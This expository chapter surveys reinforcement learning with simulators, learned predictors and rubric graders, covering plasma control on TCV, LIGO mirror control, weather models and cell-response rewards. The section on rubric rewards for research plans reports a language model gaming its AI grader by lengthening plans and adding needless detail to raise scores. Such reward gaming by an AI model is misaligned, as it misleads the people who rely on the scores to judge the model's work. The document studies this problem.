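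Sometimes the equations and parameters are both known, but the calculation is still too large. Turbulence is the standard example. The Navier–Stokes equations have described flowing water since the nineteenth century, but turbulent water contains eddies of many sizes. The Reynolds number, Re, measures the fluid's inertia relative to its internal friction. The largest eddies are roughly Re^(3/4) times as wide as the smallest, so a three-dimensional grid that captures all of them needs about Re^(9/4) points. At Re = 1,000,000, that is 3 × 10¹³ points. Storing the pressure and the three components of velocity at each point would take about a petabyte for a single instant. Engineers therefore replace the small eddies with approximate formulas, whose errors vary from one flow to another.

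### Plasma control on a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. Plasmas are turbulent, and nobody can simulate all the turbulence during training. But a controller that only has to keep the plasma in the right shape and place may not need such a detailed simulation.

A tall, narrow plasma holds its heat better than a round one but is harder to control, because it is unstable and can drift towards the wall within milliseconds. Engineers usually build separate controllers for position, current and shape, and have to redesign much of this system for each new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these controllers with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network read the magnetic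 sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils ten thousand times a second.

The simulator Degrave and colleagues trained it in treated the magnetic force and the plasma's pressure as balanced at every moment, and it didn't calculate how heat moves through the plasma. They represented the missing physics with a few adjustable numbers, including the plasma's electrical resistance and pressure. For each number, they used past experiments to find a plausible range, then drew a new value for every episode, a targeted form of domain randomisation. They also added measured delays and noise to the simulated sensors and power supplies.

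Some errors were too large for this. The researchers knew that the simulator represented certain conditions badly, so they ended the episode with a large penalty whenever the plasma entered them. The real power supplies could also stick when a coil's current changed direction. In some experiments, the team therefore lowered the reward for currents near zero, and the policy learned to cross zero with a higher voltage. People can write a fault into the reward like this only if they already know about it.

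Training used 5,000 copies of the simulator and usually took one to three days. The policy then ran on TCV with no further training. In the first full test, the plasma's boundary had a typical error of 0.75 centimetres, well within the goal of 2 centimetres, though the method used to locate the boundary is accurate only to about 1 centimetre. Other policies produced several plasma shapes that fusion researchers want to study, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the planned 200 milliseconds.

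The simulator was far slower than the machine. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that one second of plasma takes about five hours to simulate on one processor core. The simulator was still the better place to learn, because many copies could run at once and none could break. The 1,000 copies in this follow-up project could produce about 4,800 simulated seconds a day. A tokamak firing a one-second pulse every 15 minutes around the clock would produce 96 seconds of plasma a day.

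A simulated pulse can also start in the middle, whereas on the real machine a learner would have to get through the early stages every time. Tracey and colleagues had some copies practise only the later stages of a pulse and others the whole pulse, which cut the training time for one task from about 40 hours to about 10.

They then tried to make the policy more precise by giving high rewards only for very small errors. The table shows the average error in the plasma's boundary for a simple task, with one real pulse per policy.

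| Policy | Error in simulation | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Updated training | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Updated training, stricter reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. Each version was tested in only one pulse, so this could partly be chance. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance that day was near the edge of the range used in training, and that its effects built up during the pulse. Either way, once the simulated error was down to a couple of millimetres, further improvements in simulation were poor predictors of improvements on TCV.

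Researchers have since developed similar controllers for other tokamaks. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists magnetic control work for DIII-D in the United States and for EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U in China, although not all of it has reached the real machines. A controller in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) works from raw sensor values. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) hid 30 per cent of DIII-D's magnetic sensors at random in each training episode so that one policy could cope with failed sensors. The policy's average error was 2.01 centimetres in simulation. They report only that the plasma visibly followed the changing targets on the real device.

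Researchers have also used reinforcement learning for tasks other than holding a plasma's shape. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used it on DIII-D to steer away from an instability before it developed. Adishchev and colleagues want a policy to bring a plasma from its small initial form to full size, so that designers can try out a plan by stating only the current, density and shape they want. They tested their policy on 1,024 plans for EAST, all in simulation. It reached the intended type of plasma in 86 per cent of cases and kept it to the end in 58 per cent. Most failures came at high currents, where the researchers believe some of the plans were physically impossible. If so, the simulator is useful for finding the machine's limits, provided that the simulated limits match the real ones.

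### Quieter mirrors at LIGO

The ground under LIGO moves about ten trillion times as far as a gravitational wave moves the mirrors. Pendulums filter out the fast vibrations, and a controller corrects the slow ones. But the controller's sensors are noisy, and it passes some of that noise on to the mirrors. A stronger correction holds the mirrors steadier below 3 hertz but adds more noise between 10 and 30 hertz, where signals from some of the heaviest black hole mergers lie. After more than a decade of improvements, the hardest of these control loops still didn't fully meet its specification.

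Buchli and colleagues at Google DeepMind, LIGO and the Gran Sasso Science Institute trained a neural network to run that loop, using a method they call Deep Loop Shaping. To build a simulator, they first measured how the detector in Livingston, Louisiana, responded to small pushes, then fitted a simple linear model to the results. For each episode, they varied the frequency of the instability and the strength of the ground motion.

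The reward multiplies several scores between 0 and 1. One measures how steadily the mirrors point, and others fall if the controller is too active in frequency bands that should stay quiet. If three scores are all 0.95, the reward is 0.86. If one of them drops to 0.05, the reward is 0.045, so the policy can't make up for a noisy signal by pointing the mirrors a little more steadily.

The policy worked on the real detector without further training. It reduced the noise from this loop by a factor of more than 30 between 10 and 30 hertz, and by up to 100 in parts of that range. The best version ran for just over ten minutes in December 2024, and earlier tests that year added more than an hour. The experiment removed an obstacle that would have hidden improvements elsewhere, but LIGO as a whole did not become 30 times more sensitive, because this was one loop of many and other sources of noise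 remain.

The model was inaccurate below about 0.1 hertz because it left out the upper parts of the pendulums. This did little harm, since other controllers handle most of the very slow motion. Older, standard optimisation methods produced linear controllers that did about as well in simulation. Buchli and colleagues considered them too aggressive and unstable to try on the observatory, so nobody knows how the best of them would have done on the real mirrors.

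On both TCV and LIGO, the policy received new readings hundreds or thousands of times a second, so it could correct a wrong prediction almost immediately. The main unknowns were also a few numbers with known ranges. The approach would be much less promising for a machine whose faults nobody can list in advance.

### Learning on the machine itself

Tuning a quantum processor is closer to that case. Superconducting processors, a common type, store information in small electrical circuits called qubits and use microwave pulses to carry out operations. A laptop can easily solve the equations for one or two qubits. But each qubit differs slightly from its neighbours, the cables distort the pulses, and microscopic defects in the material appear and disappear, so a pulse that is perfect in the simulator may work poorly on the actual qubit.

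A real quantum processor runs quickly, and it has much of the convenience of a simulator with none of the simulator's errors. By the usual statistical standards, telling an operation that fails 0.1 per cent of the time from one that fails 0.2 per cent of the time takes about 23,500 runs of each. At 10,000 runs a second, both sets take about five seconds. A failed run does no damage, and the qubits are soon ready to start again.

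In 2021 Yuval Baum and colleagues at the company Q-CTRL let a reinforcement learning program design pulses directly on an IBM quantum computer, without a model of the hardware. Some of its single-qubit operations were up to three times as fast as the standard ones. A Yale team used similar training on its own device in a 2023 experiment on quantum error correction, in which corrected information lasted 2.27 times as long as the best uncorrected version. In 2025 Google researchers based the reward on the errors that error correction constantly detects, which let them tune the processor while it was computing. When they deliberately made the settings drift, the error rate was 3.5 times as stable as without the learning program.

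Particle accelerators have many more parts and far fewer trials to spare. The magnets are never exactly where the drawings put them, and the state of the beam on entry changes from day to day. Operators often use Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings with as few measurements as possible. A statistical model uses the readings so far to give every untested setting x a predicted result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). A common rule is then to test the setting with the highest value of

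μ(x) + κσ(x)

where κ determines how much the search favours the unknown. Suppose setting A has a predicted brightness of 70 with an uncertainty of 2, and setting B has 64 with an uncertainty of 6. If κ = 2, A scores 74 and B scores 76, so the operator tries B. The reading improves the model, and the cycle repeats.

In 2020 Joseph Duris and colleagues used this method to adjust the magnets that focus the electron beam of the X-ray laser at SLAC in California. It was faster than the search algorithm used before. The same year, Verena Kain and colleagues at CERN trained reinforcement learning policies directly on a beamline. For one of these tests they chose an electron beam, where bad steering is far less risky than in Åarrestad's example.

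Bayesian optimisation finds one good group of settings and may have to search again when the machine changes. Reinforcement learning produces a policy that can respond to whatever state the machine is in, but the policy must be trained first. In 2024, Jan Kaiser and colleagues compared the two methods on ARES, an electron accelerator in Hamburg, using each to steer and focus the beam with five magnets. They trained the policy in a simulator with varied conditions. On the real accelerator, it generally reached a better beam in fewer steps than Bayesian optimisation, but it took much more work to prepare.

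| | Bayesian optimisation | RL trained on the machine | RL trained in a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on the machine before it is useful | Often a few dozen | Hundreds to many thousands | Few or none |
| Needs a simulator | No | No | Yes |
| When conditions change | Searches again, perhaps using old readings | Reacts at once to changes like those in training | The same |
| Suits | Occasional tuning of a few settings | Frequent tuning where trials are quick and safe | Tasks that need constant correction |

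Bayesian optimisation is usually the sensible choice for a machine that someone tunes once a month, but it couldn't have controlled the TCV tokamak, where the controller must make a new decision every tenth of a millisecond.

Simulators can be useful even when the training happens on the real machine. In 2024 Lea Richtmann and colleagues trained a policy to aim a laser into an optical fibre using imprecise motors. They tested algorithms and rewards in a rough virtual version of the apparatus, then discarded the policies trained there and trained from scratch on the real one. Nan Jiang calls a simulator used this way a vibe simulator. The final policy got about 90 per cent of the light into the fibre, comparable to a human expert.

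### Designing an experiment in a simulator

A simulator can also help physicists decide what to build. Leong (2026), in *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined*, recounts how the physicist Mario Krenn left an algorithm to search overnight for an arrangement of optical parts that his team had failed to find. By morning the algorithm had found one that worked in theory, though it looked strange to the researchers. The team later built it and in 2018 reported creating a three-photon quantum state that nobody had produced before.

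In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, who also worked on Deep Loop Shaping, applied the idea to gravitational-wave detectors. Their program starts with a crowded grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. A mirror that reflects no light has the same effect as no mirror, so by gradually changing how much each one reflects, the program can remove parts and reach a completely different layout. For each version, a simulator calculates the noise that would hide a passing wave, and the program makes small changes to reduce it.

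The best layouts could survey up to 50 times the volume of space that the leading human designs could, which means seeing about 3.7 times as far, since volume grows with the cube of distance. The simulator is more trustworthy here than in many other uses because the behaviour of light in mirrors and lenses is so well understood, but the comparison is still between two simulated detectors.

To turn a layout into a working instrument, builders have to make mirrors to the required precision, keep heat from bending them, and stop stray light from reaching the detector. They also need control loops to hold every part in position. LIGO's loops took years of work, and a layout with more mirrors may need more of them, each of which can add noise. If the simulation leaves out these problems, the search can't penalise designs for them and may well favour designs that would be very hard to run. Researchers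 can check a tabletop design in a few months or years of laboratory work, but testing a detector with arms several kilometres long is one of the most expensive trials in science.

### Physics questions from a physics engine

A simulator's errors do the most harm when a policy has to control something real. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using MuJoCo to generate exam questions for language models. A program connects blocks, pulleys, slopes and other parts at random, simulates what happens, and turns the recording into a question.

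For example, two blocks of 5 and 3 kilograms hang from a string over a pulley, and the question is how fast they are moving after 2 seconds. Ignoring friction and the weight of the pulley, the acceleration is (5 − 3)/(5 + 3) × 9.81 ≈ 2.45 metres per second squared, so the answer is about 4.9 metres per second. The model gets a reward if its answer is within 5 per cent of the simulated value. This margin allows for small numerical errors in the simulation, but an answer based on a mistake in the physics will usually fall outside it.

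A model could have answered some questions correctly with bad reasoning. For example, if a block rests on a wedge and the two happen to move together, a model can treat them as one object and still get the right number. The researchers simulated each scene again with a part removed or a joint glued in place, and threw out the question if the answer stayed the same. This removed about 15 per cent of the questions. They also cut recordings short when something unplanned happened, such as a block hitting a pulley.

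Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the models on at most about 6,400 questions, all from the simulator, then tested them on 77 mechanics problems from past International Physics Olympiads.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 19.8% | 25.2% |
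| Qwen3, 30 billion | 35.6% | 40.0% |

A gain of 4.4 percentage points on 77 problems is only three or four more correct answers, but all five models improved. The 32-billion-parameter model also gained 17.9 points on JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian entrance examination. That model did better on mathematics competitions too, so some of the improvement may come from more careful reasoning in general rather than from learning physics.

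The paper describes this as transfer from simulation to the real world, but an Olympiad problem describes a simplified world. Unless stated otherwise, its strings don't stretch and its pulleys have no friction. MuJoCo is much closer to that world than to a real workshop, which helps explain why a modest amount of simulated practice was useful.

### Solving the problem and running the experiment

Stronger models can solve problems far harder than those in Olympiads. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. A leading expert on the topic would typically need up to about a day to solve one, and physicists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of about $2.33 per problem. Without internet access, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude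 Opus 5.5 each still solved 46, apparently because the models had learned much of the published literature.

In one problem, the agent had to take a calculation about black holes from a paper on five-dimensional space, adapt it to four dimensions, and write a program to solve the resulting equations. One contributor had needed about a day to do this with his own earlier work to hand. In several other cases, the researchers marked Astra wrong, then found that the mistake was in the expert's solution. The one problem Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved it either.

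Every problem had a definite numerical answer that could be found with known techniques. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach such a calculation only late in their work, after building a theory and deciding what to ask of it. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the first is too hard, and the questions agents suggest tend to focus on dull details. They say they can't quantify these impressions. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) gives one measure of the difference. On 82 problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, Astra had an average success rate of 14.0 per cent. That is far below 98 per cent, but the literature had no solution to any of these problems.

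Automated experiments are at a much earlier stage. One of the most advanced in optics is a robotic laboratory at MIT. Precise optics experiments can take months, largely because people have to keep adjusting lasers, mirrors and lenses by hand (Chu, 2026, *Robotic lab sets up and runs optics experiments on demand*). In *A Framework for Closed-Loop Robotic Assembly, Alignment and Self-Recovery* (Choi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm started with ten parts scattered on a table and built a laser cavity, in which light bounces between mirrors and gains strength as it passes through a crystal. The job took 50 operations and 30 minutes, according to Spider's Web's *Naukowiec może iść do domu. To laboratorium samo zrobi eksperymenty* (2026).

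The arm can place a part to within about a tenth of a millimetre, which isn't accurate enough for the most sensitive parts. The system therefore moves a part slightly, uses a camera to measure how far the beam shifts, and calculates the next move. If moving the part 0.2 millimetres reduces the beam's error from 1.0 to 0.6 millimetres, another 0.3 should remove the rest. Small motors turn the knobs that adjust the mirrors' angles, and the system uses Bayesian optimisation to decide how far to turn them. This aligned the beams from all ten starting positions in an average of 5.5 rounds. It took so few trials that the system could learn on the real mirrors, without a simulator.

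The system can also restore the laser after a disturbance. When the researchers moved a lens by about a centimetre, it succeeded in all ten tests, taking just under three minutes on average. When they turned the mirror knobs at random, it succeeded in nine out of ten.

These are impressive results for a field that still does most of its work by hand, but a person supplied the layout, and the parts sat in special housings with printed codes and magnetic bases. The robot did not choose what to measure or why. *A Programmable Optics Cloud Laboratory* (2026) describes the next step, a common set of commands that would let researchers run such a table remotely. Even then, at 30 minutes a build, one table could produce at most 48 laser cavities a day, not counting the time needed to measure anything with them. Astra's calculations have no such limit, because a laboratory can run more copies at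 once.

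## Learned simulators and other substitutes for experiments

When experiments are slow, a model can learn to predict their results from records of earlier ones. This learned simulator needs no equations, and it may predict in a second a result that a laboratory would take days to measure. But the records cover only what people have already tried. Suppose a chemist has measured a reaction's yield at temperatures from 20 to 80 degrees. A model fitted to those measurements may be very accurate at 50 degrees, but they provide no evidence about 150 degrees, where the product might break down. The model is therefore least reliable for experiments unlike those in the records, which are the ones a discoverer most wants to try.

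*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) examines models that generate video of a road as a simulated car drives along it. These models learn mostly from recordings of human drivers, who rarely steer toward a wall, so the models have little basis for showing what happens when a faulty self-driving program does. The paper calls this the action-coverage gap. More recordings of ordinary driving won't help much. The game-playing program MuZero avoided the problem because it kept playing real games, so its training data came to include whatever moves its policy preferred.

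### Weather: where learned simulators won

Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations for moving air, heat and moisture on a supercomputer. A learned model predicts a later snapshot of the world's weather from an earlier one, then repeats the process from its own prediction. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes one that learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and a database of nearly 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one Google AI chip. For storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that had previously taken about a decade.

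The model also did well in the 2026 hurricane season. Up to 6 September, it predicted storms' paths more accurately than every other publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. At five days, its errors were up to 30 per cent smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). This is a demanding comparison because the center's forecasters can consult DeepMind's model, although they also give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts from changing abruptly between updates. In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming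 hurricane forecasts* (2026).

The results for storm strength were less impressive. DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did best. The European forecasting centre's AI model was less accurate than a forecast based on past averages. In August its developers added a correction that cut the error to about a third of its previous level in tests on 2025 storms.

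*Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* (Kieu, 2026) gives two reasons why strength is harder to predict. Nobody has a complete, finely detailed three-dimensional record of storms, and small disturbances inside a hurricane may grow chaotically. Training a model to minimise its error can then smooth out the extremes. If a storm is equally likely to reach 100 or 160 miles per hour, the single forecast with the smallest average squared error is 130, which will be wrong in both cases. Forecasters therefore need a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities. DeepMind's model now generates 1,000 scenarios for each storm.

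Equations still contributed to this success. ERA5, a standard record for training AI weather models, combines past observations with a physics-based model to fill in places where nobody took measurements. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center likewise says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that physics-based models provided the baseline from which the AI models learned.

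Researchers disagree about how well learned models forecast unfamiliar conditions. *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (2026) cites evidence that AI models underestimate how often weather breaks records and by how much. But *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that AI models that forecast probabilities beat the leading physics-based system even on record heat. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which covers 178 tropical cyclones, found that two AI models in regular use beat that system by a wider margin near the storms than over the whole globe. Learned models can evidently handle some rare events. But a record heatwave usually exceeds the old record only slightly, while a new drug may be unlike anything in the training data.

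Few sciences have records like these. One version of ERA5 used for training covers 1979 to 2021 at six-hour intervals, which gives about 63,000 snapshots with the same variables each time. Biologists' records, by contrast, come from many kinds of cells, and laboratories often measure them differently. Forecasters also find out within days whether a forecast was right, at almost no extra cost. Most importantly, forecasters only observe the weather, so their models never have to predict the effect of an action that nobody has taken, and the action-coverage gap largely doesn't affect them. It would affect a model that had to predict what happens if people spray particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet.

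### Predicted cell responses as rewards

A learned model can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Istrate, Milletari and colleagues (2025), in *rbio1*, did this for a language model called rBio. It answers questions such as whether turning down gene A in a certain type of cell would change the activity of gene B. If an experiment has already settled the question, the reward is simple:

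r_hard = 1 if the answer matches the experiment, and 0 otherwise

For other questions, a small neural network M that learned from real experiments estimates how likely each answer is. This "soft" reward is

r_soft = p(answer | question, M)

If M gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, answering yes earns a reward of 0.8 and answering no earns 0.2. The reward reflects M's uncertainty, but the group-relative method that rBio used can remove this information. Suppose the model writes four answers, two yes and two no. The rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the advantages are +1 for yes and −1 for no. If M gives "yes" a probability of only 0.51, the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. A near-guess by M can therefore change the model as much as a confident prediction. Differences in rBio's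 other rewards, such as those for correct formatting, reduce this effect but don't reliably remove it.

Istrate and colleagues tested rBio on real measurements from four human cell lines. In one test, M learned from three cell lines and supplied the rewards for the fourth. The resulting models did about as well as models whose rewards came from experiments. The table gives the paper's main comparison, plus a last column calculated from the paper's averages.

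| Model | Real effects it found | Non-effects it recognised | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 53% | 52% | 15% |
| rBio, rewards from experiments | 83% | 94% | 69% |
| rBio, rewards from M | 81% | 90% | 57% |
| SUMMER, an earlier system | 63% | 97% | 78% |

Predicted rewards were almost as good as experimental ones for finding real effects, but they led to more false alarms. A laboratory that followed up every "yes" would waste 43 per cent of its experiments instead of 31 per cent. Asking rBio to reason step by step before answering improved both versions.

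The predictions were also useful as a supplement to experiments. With a fifth of the training data, the F1 score, which combines the first and last columns of the table, was 0.58 using rewards from experiments alone, 0.59 using predictions alone, and 0.65 using a mixture. But M's predictions can only reflect what it learned from earlier experiments. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* acknowledges that training on such soft outcomes risks producing an inaccurate model.

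### Archived measurements as rewards

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *PertMind*, avoided prediction errors in the main reward by taking it directly from an archive. Tahoe-100M holds about 100 million profiles of cells, most of them after treatment with a drug. Each question names a cell line, a drug and a gene, and the model must say whether the gene's activity goes up, goes down or doesn't reliably change. "Up" requires at least a 1.5-fold rise with good statistical support. The researchers discarded unclear cases. The reward is

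R = R_gene + 0.15 R_pathway + 0.05 R_format

R_gene is 1 if the answer matches the measurement and 0 otherwise. R_pathway is the share of related pathways (groups of genes that work together) whose direction the model also predicts correctly. It counts up to three pathways, and only those with a clear direction in the data. R_format is 1 if the answer follows the required layout.

An answer that gets everything right except the gene earns 0.20, while one that gets only the gene right earns 1. The smaller rewards therefore can't raise a wrong answer's score above a right one's, but they give partial credit when every answer in a group gets the gene wrong. They are based on gene activity, so they don't confirm that a pathway was switched on.

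PertMind, which has 4 billion parameters, matched or slightly beat a system built on Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash on five cell lines it had not seen in training. Adding the pathway reward to the gene reward improved results, but describing the pathways in the question did not. The correct biological information in the reward evidently mattered, because with shuffled pathway labels the model did worse than it had after imitation training alone.

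PertMind trained only on predicting the effects of drugs, but some of its skill carried over to a different task. It had to identify which of 69 candidate genetic changes had caused a given shift between two states of human immune cells, and it did nearly as well as a specialised model. It also wrote background notes that helped three large language models choose promising genes for 334 past laboratory screens.

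All of these tests used real measurements, but the main one tested the model on new cells rather than new drugs. The same drugs and genes could appear in training, and the question could include the result for that drug and gene in another cell line. Tahoe-100M can only be used to reward predictions about experiments that somebody has run, so it can't provide a reward when the model proposes a new compound. Wu and colleagues also warn that the model may reach the right answer by a shortcut, since the reward doesn't check its written explanation.

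### A predictor that keeps running some experiments

Lin and colleagues, who trained a language model to propose better ways of training other models, dealt with new actions more directly. Their predictor, GPT-6 Sol, started with the results of 100 real training runs and predicted the gain from each new proposal. The basic reward was

r = clip(ĝ/τ, −6, 6)

where ĝ is the predicted gain and τ is a typical scale for that task. Clipping replaces anything above 6 with 6 and anything below −6 with −6, so a few wild predictions can't dominate the training.

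Three times during training, the researchers ran some of the current proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the results to the predictor's records. The whole process used 200 real runs. They then judged the trained model by running its proposals on tasks it had not seen. The table covers models that write text one token at a time and reports gains in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Source of proposals | Average real gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
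|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results | 6.2 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 39.2% |

The trained model's proposals were better on average, although almost two in five still did harm. Lin and colleagues spent about $40,100 generating the data, compared with $60,000 for the 300 results given to GPT-6 Sol. The trained model kept its advantage when they left an entire family of language models out of the training data and tested it on that family.

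A predictor that received no new results shows how quickly the action-coverage gap can develop. Early in training, it picked the better of two proposals 72 per cent of the time. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 37 per cent, worse than chance, because training had shifted the proposals towards ones it misjudged. The updated predictor was still right 61 per cent of the time.

In one mistake, the original predictor forecast a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on its scaled measure from a change to how a small model called NanoChat learns, but the real result was −1.46. The share of NanoChat proposals that concerned the training method grew from 30 to 79 per cent without new results, but fell to 8 per cent with them. When the researchers chose which proposals to run at random instead of taking the highest-rated, the average gain fell from 17.1 to 10.8. Real experiments are especially valuable for proposals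 the predictor rates highly, because training is about to reinforce them.

This approach works when somebody can run a few hundred experiments during training. The tests covered only individual proposals, so they don't show that the model could manage a whole research project.

### Marking schemes for research plans

Most research questions have neither an archive of matching results nor a good predictor. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, rewarded research plans without running any of them. A language model read a published paper and extracted the problem its researchers had faced, along with ten requirements that a good plan should meet. A second model then wrote a plan for the problem without seeing the paper. A frozen copy of that second model, which could see the requirements, marked the plan. The reward was

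R = (requirements met / total requirements) − format penalty

A requirement counted as met only if it also passed seven general checks, such as whether the plan was specific and had no overlooked flaws. A plan in the right format that met seven of the ten requirements scored 0.7. Early versions of the training produced longer and longer plans because a long plan is more likely to mention each requirement. The researchers therefore limited plans to 750 words.

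The researchers trained one version of the model on 6,872 problems from machine-learning papers. Twenty-five experts, three to a problem, then compared its plans with the original model's on 100 new problems. They preferred the trained model's plans 70 per cent of the time and gave them an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original's. But they favoured the trained model in only 36 per cent of comparisons on feasibility, and 44 per cent on how clear the plan was to carry out. They also expected its plans to produce better results in 73 per cent of comparisons, but nobody carried out the plans to check.

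The grader's scores eventually stopped tracking the quality of the plans. After about 120 training steps, they kept rising, but a stronger model's scores no longer rose with them. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have raised the grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. They needed a better grader to know when to stop, and developers of the most advanced models may not have one.

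Only AI graders assessed the plans for medicine and other sciences, and they scored the trained models' plans 12 to 22 per cent higher in relative terms. On the machine-learning plans, a similar panel of AI graders agreed only modestly with the experts, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The higher medical scores are a reason to try the plans, but they don't show that the plans would lead to better treatments.

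Marking schemes have a gap similar to the action-coverage gap. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find a way to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. The marking scheme requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools. Rewarding what a good researcher already did is useful for teaching sound habits, but a plan that solved the problem in a completely different way could lose the mark for that requirement even if it worked better.

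### When to trust a generated world

Oefinger and colleagues propose a standard with several levels for models that simulate a world as video and then evaluate how well a policy performs in it. Each level requires the evidence from the levels below it.

| Level | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The video looks realistic and stays coherent |
| 1 | Different actions lead to suitably different results |
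| 2 | The model's reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated time, and it refuses to judge outside them |
| 3 | Developers can tell whether a failure came from the generated world or from the policy |
| 4 | Within the stated conditions, success in the generated world predicts success in reality |

Realistic output doesn't make a model suitable for evaluation. The researchers tested two driving models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips to see whether the more realistic model would at least follow commands better. Vista's videos were closer to real footage by the standard measure, but Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for Vista and 12.5 per cent by chance. Epona's average path also stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded one for 3.2 seconds, twice as long as Vista's.

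Both models reached level 1. Oefinger and colleagues measured only part of level 2, because they didn't compare the models' responses with real physics or test whether the models could detect unfamiliar conditions. Levels 3 and 4 need data from real driving, which more computing can't replace. The standard is still a proposal, and testing two models isn't enough to show whether its levels are in the right order. But its main requirements also make sense for models that predict how cells behave or how experiments turn out. Such a model should have a record of correct predictions for the kind of action being evaluated, and a way to withhold a prediction when it has no such record.

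### Screening rare candidates

Even when a predictor has a good record, most of the candidates it passes can be bad, as with the cell test in the earlier drug example. This would happen if 1 per cent of 10,000 compounds were good and the predictor classified both good and bad ones correctly 90 per cent of the time.

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds | 100 | 9,900 |
| Passed by the predictor | 90 | 990 |

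It passes 1,080 compounds, of which 90 (8.3 per cent) are good. This is still a great help to a laboratory, which now needs about 12 tests instead of 100 to find each good compound. It works much less well as a reward, because about 92 per cent of the compounds that earn the reward are bad.

If the predictor is right only 70 per cent of the time about unfamiliar compounds, it will pass 70 good ones and 2,970 bad ones, and the share of good ones drops to 2.3 per cent. A second predictor can help if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Two such predictors, each right 90 per cent of the time, would both pass 81 good compounds and 99 bad ones, so 45 per cent of the compounds that passed both would be good. But two predictors trained on the same archive are likely to share many mistakes.

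A single predictor that passed 90 of the 100 good compounds would have to reject about 99.1 per cent of the bad ones for half of the compounds it passed to be good. To find out whether it does, a laboratory has to test a sample of the compounds, including some that the predictor rejected.

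## Learning directly from laboratory experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The laboratory is the environment, each experiment is an action, and the reward is what the researchers want to increase, such as the yield of a protein. Using real experiments avoids the errors of a simulator, but the software still learns about each experiment only through robots and instruments, which also make errors.

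*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the conditions the software commands, the conditions the robot produces, and what the instrument measures. Suppose the software sets a temperature of 800 °C, but the furnace reaches only 770 °C and no product forms. The learner gets a reward of 0 for an experiment that might have worked at 800 °C. As Xu and colleagues point out, the learner can't tell from a single reward whether the experiment was badly chosen or badly run. Finding the cause takes further measurements, which use time and material.

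### Adam and Eve

The first laboratory of this kind was Adam, a robot that began running growth experiments on yeast at the end of 2005. According to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, its task was to find the unidentified genes for enzymes that biologists knew yeast must have. Adam used a logical model of yeast's metabolism and a search for similar genes to propose candidates, then chose experiments to help distinguish between the candidates.

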